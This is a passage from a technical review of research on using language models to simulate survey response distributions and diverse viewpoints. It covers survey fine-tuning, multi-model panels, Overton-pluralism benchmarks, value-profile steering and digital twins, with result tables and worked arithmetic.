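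Averaged over five models, the effect on questions about science and health differed widely between regions. The score is 100 for a perfect match and falls as the rescaled Wasserstein distance grows:

| Region | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Western Africa | 80.6 | 89.4 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

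The prompts behind these figures didn't name a region, and the regression's only input is the predicted share. Every region therefore gets essentially the same corrected answer, and moving it closer to Central Africans' responses can move it away from northern Europeans'. The losses seem to come from using one distribution for everybody. But naming the group helped little. Across all three surveys, the average score for corrected percentages was 86.2 when the prompt named a group and 85.1 when it didn't.

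### New countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. They then tested the models separately on African and middle-income countries that weren't in the training data and on new questions about politics.

As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with another picked at random. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where 1 is a perfect match and the score falls with Jensen–Shannon divergence:

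| | New African countries, familiar questions | New African countries, new questions | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.650 | 0.589 | 0.613 |
| Trained, wrong country named | 0.826 | 0.751 | 0.786 |
| Trained, right country named | 0.881 | 0.783 | 0.823 |

Training raised the score by 0.210 on average, and 0.173 of that gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. So roughly four fifths of the improvement came from learning how people in general answer such questions, or how spread out their answers are. The rest came from naming the right country, which mattered more on questions where the model had seen how answers varied across 46 other countries.

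New questions were also harder than new countries. On a different international survey, Pew's, training raised the same model's score from 0.617 to 0.767 in one set of countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 in another. The trained models' answers still varied less between countries than people's did.

A natural benchmark for familiar questions is the average answer in the training countries. Cao and colleagues report that this average scores only 0.509 in the African countries. That is hard to reconcile with their control, in which the model scores 0.826 when given the wrong country's name. The model in the control is presumably giving something close to a typical country's answers, so the true average should score about as well. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the model beats a simple average.

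### Later years and simple statistics

The OpinionQA test for SubPOP provides little evidence about forecasting, because most of its questions come from earlier rounds of the panel than the training data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) tests a fine-tuned model on later surveys and compares it with ordinary statistics. The model was fine-tuned on more than 12 million published response distributions from groups in about 40 countries. It receives the national result for a question and predicts how a particular group's result differs.

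Imam compared it with three simpler methods. One assumes that every group matches the national figure. "Carry-forward" adds the group's most recent published gap from that figure. The demographic statistical model adds the group's typical gap on earlier questions with the same answer format. If young Spaniards usually choose "strongly agree" three points less often than Spain as a whole, it subtracts three points from the national figure. The table gives total variation distances:

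| | 278 held-out questions | Surveys conducted after the base model's release |
|---|---|---|
| National figure | 0.0556 | 0.0506 |
| Carry-forward | 0.0554 | 0.0405 |
| Demographic statistical model | 0.0509 | 0.0496 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.0449 | 0.0458 |

On the held-out questions, the fine-tuned model put 4.5% of answers in the wrong place, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model, which is a 12% lower error. On the later surveys, which mostly repeated questions from earlier years, looking up the group's last known gap worked better than using the fine-tuned model.

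General-purpose models did even better on both kinds of test. Given the same national figures, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 had errors of 0.037 and 0.033 on a sample of new questions, compared with 0.047 for the fine-tuned model. On the later surveys, the Claude models' errors were 0.037–0.039. Their training data may have included some of the published results, but fine-tuning a smaller model on survey data doesn't guarantee that it will outperform general-purpose models. On opinion surveys from series in the fine-tuned model's training data, it and the two Claude models were about equally accurate, and all three were more accurate than the statistical model.

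The fine-tuned model was less accurate than the national figure on survey series outside its main training data. Its error was 0.0815 against 0.0795 on a survey of social attitudes, and 0.0508 against 0.0422 on a study of attitudes to migration. Imam, who founded the company that sells the model, doesn't disclose the data sources or training details, so other researchers can't reproduce the results exactly.

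These comparisons are more favourable to language models than Ratto's, in which simulated groups were less accurate than the survey average. The difference is that Imam's model starts from the average and only has to predict how a group departs from it. This makes it useful for estimating groups' responses after a national survey, but it still needs that survey. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2026) supports a similar approach. Its method trains a model on how response distributions change between groups as well as on the distributions themselves, and reduced the real data required by 53–69% on five public surveys.

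### From multiple choice to free text

People mostly use models to write text, and a model can match the distribution of survey answers without expressing the same range of views in its writing. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B on OpinionQA's lettered answers and found no discernible change in its written replies to eight test prompts, which included questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell in almost all of the 15 subjects shown.

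Training on short written answers worked less well. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as one asking for things that people read besides books, each with the answers of 100 people. On new questions, the total variation distance fell from about 0.74 to 0.67. MMLU accuracy rose this time, but the model got worse at other tasks. It cut off about a third of its short stories and ended its jokes before the punchline. A model this small may be unusually easy to damage.

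In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on a much wider range of distributions. Their collection has more than 90 tasks, covering opinions, preferences between chatbots, poems and random numbers, among others. Each training example starts with a description of a task, followed by many outputs in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it must spread its probability over everything that fits. With each further output, it can narrow the possibilities down to a particular person or distribution.

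On seven datasets from sources outside the training data, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.069 for the trained models, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the developers' own assistants. In 21 comparisons with base models, Spectrum Tuning did better in ten, tied in ten and did worse in one. The base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the trained models put over 90% on them.

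Sorensen and colleagues found that the method mostly preserves the base model's ability to predict free text written by people, including opinions on political questions. The trained models matched the base models in 28 cases, beat them in four and did worse in one. But they were much better at producing varied text on request. Given only a description of a task, they produced an average of 37 different valid outputs in 100 attempts, compared with 12 for the assistants and six for the base models. The trained models did worse than the assistants on general tests of ability, and they often ignored requirements such as a limit of five words.

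In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers into free text before training. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries in a values survey of 156,658 people across 92 countries. A language model then wrote several everyday dilemmas for each person and each of 41 groups of questions. For each dilemma, it wrote one response that fitted the person's answers and one that conflicted with them, producing about 500,000 pairs in total. The researchers then trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for five countries with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable without a separate reward model.

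The researchers tested these models on 900 open-ended dilemmas, and another language model scored the replies on nine cultural dimensions. Training reduced the distance between the replies' scores and the country's known scores by 15.7% for Japan and up to 27.7% for India. In a blind comparison, people from India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's reply as more typical of their country with an estimated probability of 66%. The result for Brazil alone, 58%, wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had picked the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference may be weaker in ordinary use.

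The five trained models resembled each other far more than the five countries do. On the seven-point scale, the average difference was 0.494 between the countries' scores and 0.089 between the models', or 18% as much. For India, training reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943. If another country's model differs from India's by the average 0.089, its error for India can be at most about 1.03, still far below the untrained model's 1.304. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be a shift that all five models share, as in the World Values Survey experiment with the wrong country names.

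The training data did contain differences between countries. A simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from the generated responses 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Switching from DPO to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the share of variation preserved to 23%, and a second pass through the data raised it to 30%. But the scores measure only each model's average position, so they can't show whether its replies vary as much as people's views within the country.

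## Systems built to hold several viewpoints

Survey training moves a model's probabilities closer to a population's, but it doesn't always change what the model writes. Other methods directly target the range of views in its replies. Some divide the work among several models. MaxMin-RLHF and calibrated ensembles use several reward models, and Modular Pluralism uses several language models.

### Several small models and one editor

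Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, combine a large main model with a panel of small "community models". They made six of these by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, with separate models for news and social media. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment on it. For Overton pluralism, the main model reads all the comments and writes one reply that draws on them. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that. For distributional pluralism, it computes its answer probabilities once for each comment, and software takes a weighted average:

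d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_kd_k

Here d₁ is the distribution with the first comment in view, and the weights w add up to one.

The weights matter because the number of models on the panel is arbitrary. Suppose a panel has one left-wing and one right-wing model. The main model puts 80% on "yes" after reading the left-wing comment and 20% after reading the right-wing one, so equal weights give 50%. A developer then replaces the left-wing model with two, one trained on newspapers and one on Reddit, and the main model still puts 80% on "yes" after reading either one's comment. Equal weights now give (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60%, because the left has twice the weight of the right, even though nobody in the population has changed their mind. Giving the two left-wing models 1/4 each and the right-wing model 1/2 brings the figure back to 50%.

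Feng and colleagues suggest weighting the models by population data, such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. This works when each model represents a group whose size is known, but nobody knows what share of the public thinks like left-wing Reddit users.

In the original tests, the panel helped with all three kinds of pluralism. With ChatGPT as the main model, the system picked a group's most common answer to OpinionQA questions 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ChatGPT alone. On GlobalOpinionQA, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from countries' answers fell from 0.435 to 0.316. Some of this drop may come from averaging, since averaging conflicting distributions produces a flatter one and ChatGPT's own probabilities were too concentrated. Across models, the improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), which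 is consistent with the panel being trained mostly on American text. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7% on average.

The main model's editing is the weak point. Its final replies reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of the sentences in those replies drew on none of the comments.

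*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health, where religion, culture and personal values often lead people to different answers. Its benchmark for Overton pluralism has 1,649 situations, such as refusing a vaccination, each with a list of about seven relevant values. A classifier checks how many of these values a reply expresses. Averaged over eight assistants, the replies covered 26% of the values with no special instruction, 30% when a one-line instruction asked for diverse perspectives, and 20% under Modular Pluralism. For every assistant, the instruction led to higher coverage than Modular Pluralism.

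The comparison is somewhat biased against the panel because the classifier works sentence by sentence, so long replies score higher. ChatGPT averaged 11.6 sentences with the instruction and 5.2 with the panel. Human judges rated the panel more favorably than GPT-4 did, but the plain instruction was the panel's strongest competitor under both. The panel also came closer to its competitors on the task of matching a distribution of answers.

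Together, the six comments covered about 48% of the values in VITAL, while the replies based on them covered 15–25%. Six comments contain more sentences than one reply, which inflates the loss the classifier measures, but the loss seems too large for length to be the only cause. Shetty and colleagues attribute part of it to the main model giving more weight to comments in certain positions in the prompt, which better community models wouldn't fix. The assistants in both studies are also old, and a current model may be much better at combining the comments.

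### Asking people whether a reply represents them

OvertonBench, the 60-question benchmark mentioned earlier, tests whether people who hold a view recognise it in a model's reply, which a classifier with a list of values can't do. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions. For each question, participants wrote a short opinion, rated how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers then grouped people who voted alike. A group counts as covered if its average rating is at least 4 on a five-point scale, where 4 means "mostly represented", and a model's score is the average share of groups it covers. A second version of the score weights groups by size.

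These are the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions:

| | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 other questions | All questions, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
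| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

The models' overall scores differ little, and only Gemma's differs significantly from the average. The ranking also depends on the subject, as DeepSeek V3 is the best model on the 45 general questions and the worst on the political ones. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only one of the eight models scores higher. Even if a group counts as covered when any of the eight models' replies satisfies it, the unweighted score is only 0.687.

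Some of the shortfall comes from how small the groups are. About 60 people answered each question, and the method split them into seven to ten groups on average. It found 13 groups on a question about gay conversion therapy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two, for a score of 0.15, but those two contained 82% of the participants. The published shares fit a sample of 61 people with 50 in the covered groups, which would leave one person in each of the other 11. The unweighted score therefore gives one person's dissatisfaction as much weight as the approval of dozens. I don't think 0.4 means that models leave out most of the views with any real following. The weighted scores measure that better, but they are also low.

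Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for using each person's average rating of the other seven replies. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores, but in that test the predictions replaced the ratings of only one model at a time. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh in the human ratings on the political questions, ranks first in Gemini's predictions. This result supports Wu and Bodhwani's advice to check automated judges against human ratings, especially for perspectives the judge may not represent well.

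### Rewarding coverage without repetition

If software can score coverage, developers can train a model to increase it. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic do this with a single small model and no panel. Their data consist of everyday situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. The model learns to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the user, and the reward depends on the list:

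reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + a small bonus for correct format

Coverage measures how well the list matches the reference perspectives, and uniqueness is the share of the list that remains after merging near-duplicates. The reward rises in steps. A smaller network measures how similar each listed perspective is to each reference. The software accepts a pair only if each is the other's best match and their similarity passes a threshold. It then removes both and looks for the next pair, so two versions of one argument can't both earn credit.

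Suppose there are five references and the model lists four perspectives, two of which make the same point about personal freedom. If the three distinct points each match a different reference, coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 3/4, for a reward of about 1.13 before the format bonus. Replacing the duplicate with a fourth matching point raises the reward to 1.5.

The table compares the trained model with systems that received an explicit request for several views. The entailment score measures how well replies match the reference perspectives, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stood in for the human raters on OvertonBench:

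| | Entailment score | OvertonBench, automated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved the model a great deal, including on questions from outside the training data. However, the trained model beat GPT-5.4 only on the test whose references came from the same source as its training data. On OvertonBench, GPT-5.4, the larger model, did slightly better with only a prompt.

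The two measures against repetition, one-to-one matching and the uniqueness reward, both mattered. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the matching cut the entailment score from 54.6 to 39.4 on situations with five references. Removing the uniqueness reward barely changed the score, but the replies kept getting longer and were more repetitive. Giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage lowered the score to 43.7.

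A language model wrote the reference perspectives and people then reviewed them, so the model being trained gets no reward for a view missing from that list, however many people hold it. The reward also doesn't measure validity, so the model isn't penalized for a perspective that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others. Nor is the model trained to say how common each view is, so the problem of false balance remains.

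*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which introduced the PluralEval benchmark, reports that models cover fewer views after a user reveals a belief. An assistant that stores information from past conversations might therefore present the narrowest range of views to the users it has the most information about.

### Views that no candidate expresses

All preference training depends on which replies people get to compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a rater who wanted a religious one has to pick a secular one anyway, and the choice doesn't show that preference.

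To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose between four replies to each. The researchers chose three of the replies by hand to express one side of a value dimension, the other side and a balance of the two. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's usual answer. The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, and survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, against self-expression values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the replies.

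People in every country were spread widely over both dimensions. The models' replies in English fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. That figure probably overstates the mismatch, because each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices, so some of the spread between people is due to chance.

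A model answered each prompt four times. In 85% of cases, none of the four replies expressed traditional values, so a rater couldn't choose one that did. In 70%, none expressed survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't mean more varied values.

The remedy is to ask the model for all the candidates in one prompt, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Each reply then depends on those before it, which makes a repeat less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets containing a traditional reply to 60% and the share containing a survival reply to 53%. The instruction names neither value, so the models could evidently express both already.

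The results of training also depend on the contrast between candidate replies. The researchers had GPT-4o choose replies according to one value at a time and trained Llama models on the choices. With ordinary candidates, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance. With contrasting candidates from a single model, they won roughly 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that models can learn such preferences, but because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, it doesn't show that people with those values would be satisfied.

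The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median participant made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This helps with the limits of anonymous choices, because researchers can see which choices came from the same person and how far people disagree about the same replies. But *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that the dataset contains no political prompts. Raters also still can't choose a view that the model doesn't include in its four replies.

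### Steering by values

Steering gives each user a reply from one perspective, so the system needs a description of that perspective. The description is usually a group label, which risks the stereotyping described earlier. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead describe each person by their own values. They had 959 Americans complete a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as security, achievement and caring for others, and selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible.

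Each value gets a score u for how much it matters to the person, relative to that person's average. A language model then rates the value's relevance r to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system steers towards the two values with the highest u × r. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a safe job to start a company. The person scores 1.0 on caring, 0.8 on independence, 0.3 on achievement and −0.6 on security. If the model rates the relevance of caring as 0.5 and of the other three values as 1, the products are 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.6. The system steers towards independence and caring, and the prompt also includes the fact that security is a low priority.

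The model matched people's profiles better when the prompt named the selected values than when it gave each person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Naming the selected values also worked better than giving the whole profile, so selecting the relevant ones helps. Combining the prompt with a small set of extra parameters trained for each value worked best. The gains were uneven, and values concerned with personal success and power were the hardest to steer towards.

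This is evidence that the method avoids one kind of stereotype, because a reply can't score well just by sounding like a typical member of the user's group. It is weaker evidence that the reply matches the user's own view. The test compares the values in the reply with those in the profile, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they aren't trying to predict what users would decide. Two people who both put security first may still disagree about whether owning a gun makes them safer.

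Predicting people's recorded answers is a stricter test. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) build value profiles from text by a person or group and use them to predict answers in OpinionQA. For religion, the accuracy of Microsoft's small model Phi-4 rose from 44.5% to 57.4%. The profiles clearly contain information about what people think, but the steered model is still wrong more than 40% of the time. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that steering methods that are about equally good at reaching a target value differ in their effects on related values, and some shift them unpredictably.

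Ordinary post-training can make a model harder to steer before any of these methods is applied. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, in multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to, even on topics absent from the training data.

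In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, it could identify the answer but refused to give it. Further training on identification alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. Because the same network could largely reverse the loss, a shortage of parameters can't explain it. The training that caused the loss was deliberately one-sided, though, and developers of real assistants train for many aims, so the effect may be smaller in deployed models.

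Dierking and colleagues also propose a training objective to stop the default from collapsing. It maximises reward while keeping the share of replies that express each perspective close to a chosen target. In theory, this changes how often each perspective appears but leaves the mix of replies within a perspective as RLHF would make it. In their experiments, it raised the reward on one value dimension while moving the model's default stances on another closer to the target. The method relies on a language model to recognise each perspective, and the developer must choose the target shares.

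## Whether predictions of individuals add up to a population

A developer who trains a model towards target shares has to decide which perspectives count and how common each should be. Predicting every person's answers separately and adding up the results would avoid that decision. If x₁ to x_N stand for what the model knows about each of N people, the predicted share of answer y is the average of the individual probabilities:

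P(y) = [P(y | x₁) + P(y | x₂) + … + P(y | x_N)] / N

A researcher can estimate the views of religious women by averaging the model's predictions for the religious women in the sample. The prompts don't have to name the group, so the model has no label to base a stereotype on.

### Describing a person's values in words

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for modelling individuals, which preserves disagreement within groups and doesn't require different people to have answered the same questions. The paper describes each person with a value profile, a short text about the values behind that person's answers. The person can read and correct this profile, unlike the numerical weights on reward features.

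One language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generates the profile from some of a person's answers. A second model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, uses the profile to assign a probability to each possible answer to a new question. The researchers trained only the second model, on data from half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

The test measures usable information, which is the drop in cross-entropy loss on a person's actual answers when the model is given information about that person. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with the person's earlier answers in the prompt, and 0.93 with a profile written from those answers. The profile then preserves 0.07/0.10, or 70%, of the usable information in the earlier answers.

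On the four largest of six datasets, the profiles preserved more than 70%. These datasets cover American opinion, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgments, though the "raters" in the last one are 4,500 values, rights and duties instead of people. In four of the five datasets that recorded demographic traits, profiles also contained more usable information than those traits did. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicts many answers. This exception matters because OpinionQA is the large dataset most like an ordinary opinion poll.

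A few profiles could sometimes capture much of how people differed. Sorting everyone into two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% on OpinionQA, and eight profiles did about as well as one per person. On OpinionQA, the resulting groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the profiles didn't use demographic data. On toxicity, the groups didn't match any of the recorded traits, so grouping people by those traits would have missed the main disagreement.

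There is much less evidence about whole populations. Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 profiles for each new item and calculated how often two simulated raters would agree. These predicted rates explained less than 20% of the variation in how often real raters agreed. Each item had only about five real raters, so much of the remaining variation may be noise.

### Right about people, wrong about the total

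Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 0.6 probability of answering "yes", and a model knows this but nothing else about them. If it predicts each person's most likely answer, it will be right about 60% of them, and no other method can do better with the same information. But its simulated population is 100% "yes". If it instead draws each answer at random with the right probability, the population splits about 60 to 40, but the prediction matches the person only

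0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. Averaging the probabilities gives 60% without any drawing, which is enough if nobody needs a definite answer from each simulated person.

The conflict disappears if the model can tell exactly who will say "yes", because the same predictions are then right about each person and about the total. Until then, predictions follow a general rule:

variance of answers = variance of predicted averages + average variance around those predictions

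The last term can't be negative, so even perfectly calibrated predictions of people's average answers vary less than the answers do. If half of a population has a 0.6 probability of "yes" and the other half has 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the answers, coded as 1 and 0, but only 0.1 for the predicted averages.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives an example from a nutrition survey. A model cannot distinguish a 67-year-old white woman who consumes 800 kilocalories from another with the same recorded traits who consumes 2,200. If they were the only two such women, the best single prediction for both would be 1,500, which neither of them consumes. An accurate predictor should therefore produce some variance compression, and it is a mistake to treat its predicted averages as people's answers.

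Real simulations can collapse toward the most common answer almost as badly as the invented one. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) built agents from a pool of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey and predicted their votes in a past national election. The largest party won 42.6% of the real vote and 88.0% of the simulated vote. The survey doesn't record the party loyalties and feelings about candidates that decide many votes, so supporters of two very different parties can look alike in its data.

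In Özkan's survey tests, simulated answers had about half the spread of real ones at every temperature setting. Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities reproduces the right split only if those probabilities are roughly right. If a model gives "yes" a 99% probability when the correct figure is 60%, the simulated population will be nearly unanimous.

### Interviews with a thousand people

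More information about each person should reduce the problem. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person.

The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which is a ratio. It compares how often the agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey with how often the same people gave the same answers two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports these results:

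| | Matches the person's answer | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent with demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A relative score of 85% is only 10 points above the 75% scored by giving everybody the most common answer, which produces a population with no disagreement. The interviews still add information about individuals, and they also improved the simulated population. The answers of agents given demographic traits had 70% of the spread of real answers, compared with 87% for agents given interviews and survey answers. The average distance between the simulated and real distributions fell from 0.31 to 0.16 answer steps.

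In the study's economic games, the agents' average error was 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). Models fine-tuned on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24 or 0.25, but predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Park and colleagues warn that accurate predictions of individuals don't guarantee an accurate picture of the population. Three of them later co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

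### Inferring values from other answers

Interviews are expensive, but large surveys already contain many answers from each respondent. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned about 93,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey into statements such as "I feel very secure these days." They gave models up to 200 of a person's statements and asked the models to choose that person's position on 39 other questions.

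When similar answers were merged into broad positions, GPT-4o predicted a person's answer correctly 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographic traits and 63.5% with 200 statements. Guessing the world's most common answer for everyone was right 65.0% of the time, and none of the ten models tested did better. With the more detailed answers, GPT-4o was right 35.6% of the time, and guessing the most common answer was right 48.7% of the time.

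The statements contain enough information to do better. After training on other respondents, the small Llama 3.1 8B was right 74.7% of the time on the broad positions. A method that took the majority view of the respondents with the most similar answers was right 73.7% of the time. Training helped most in South America, where the untrained Llama had been least accurate. The models are from 2024, and Park's results suggest that newer ones use personal information better. All these scores count correct guesses, so Jiang and colleagues' results can't show whether the trained model would reproduce the spread of opinion in any country.

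### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model of one real person, usually a general-purpose language model with that person's record in the prompt. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) provides a public dataset for building digital twins, with the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and compared their answers with those of their twins. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale. Correlation measures whether the people who give higher answers than others also have twins that do:

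| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only ten people. The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

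Park's agents with interviews and survey answers seem to do much better. They matched their own person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time, while Peng's twins were closer to the generic model than to their own person. The newer model may explain some of this difference. The questions also differed. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of Park's test questions and gave a basis for inferring another four in ten, while Peng's questions were about unfamiliar situations.

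In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed the twins and three other sets of simulated people. In all four, predicting the average human answer to each question for everybody was more accurate than using the language model. Because Twin-2K-500 had repeated some questions after about four weeks, they could also estimate how much of people's deviation from the average is stable. About 61% of the variance was stable and 39% was noise. Even perfect predictions of the stable part would therefore have only 78% (√0.61) of the spread of real answers. The twins' predictions accounted for about 5% of the variance, so most of what they missed was stable opinion.

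This also explains how twins can vary too little as a population and too much as predictions. In Peng's most accurate set-up, the average correlation was 0.23 and the twins had about 63% of people's spread. Predictions with a correlation of 0.23 have the lowest squared error when their spread is only 23% of people's. At 63%, the squared error is

1 + 0.63² − 2 × 0.23 × 0.63 ≈ 1.11

times the error from giving everyone the average, even if the twins get every average right. Shrinking the differences between twins would make them better predictions of individuals and a worse population.

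Fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of the twins' answers to new questions from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers. But the twins captured less of people's question-specific views (1.7% of the variance, down from 4.3%), and the typical error in their average answer to a question rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The simulated population disagreed almost as much as people do, but around the wrong averages. Chiron's gains may also come largely from restored spread, so its individual predictions and question averages need the same check.

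Predictions can also match a population's distribution while being wrong about its members. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling the predictions for a question among people leaves the overall distribution unchanged, although each person now has someone else's prediction. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found a similar pattern in Twin-2K-500, where the twins often reproduced the overall effect of an experiment but contained very little information about how particular people had responded. If the correlation between twins' and people's answers is below 0.10, using the twins to refine an estimate from human answers can reduce its variance by less than 1%.

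Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested whether accuracy for individuals and accuracy for the population improve together as models get more information about each person. Both usually improved, but in 26% of the steps one improved while the other got worse. On a question about immigration, giving Qwen3-235B a quarter of the available information instead of an eighth made it about 9% more accurate for individuals. But its overestimate of the share of people who answered "quite good" rose from 4 to 13 percentage points, and the total variation distance between its answers and people's answers rose from 0.197 to 0.218.

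One method can still do well at both matching the population's distribution and predicting individuals. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a Korean survey about true and false claims on COVID-19, with 74 respondents for calibration and 1,392 for testing, and scored each person on how well they told the true claims from the false ones. Adding five respondents' answers to the prompt gave the second-closest match to the real distribution of scores, but a correlation of only 0.18 with individuals' scores. A fine-tuned model with a separate output layer for answer probabilities had both the closest match and the highest correlation, 0.37.

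### What the sum needs

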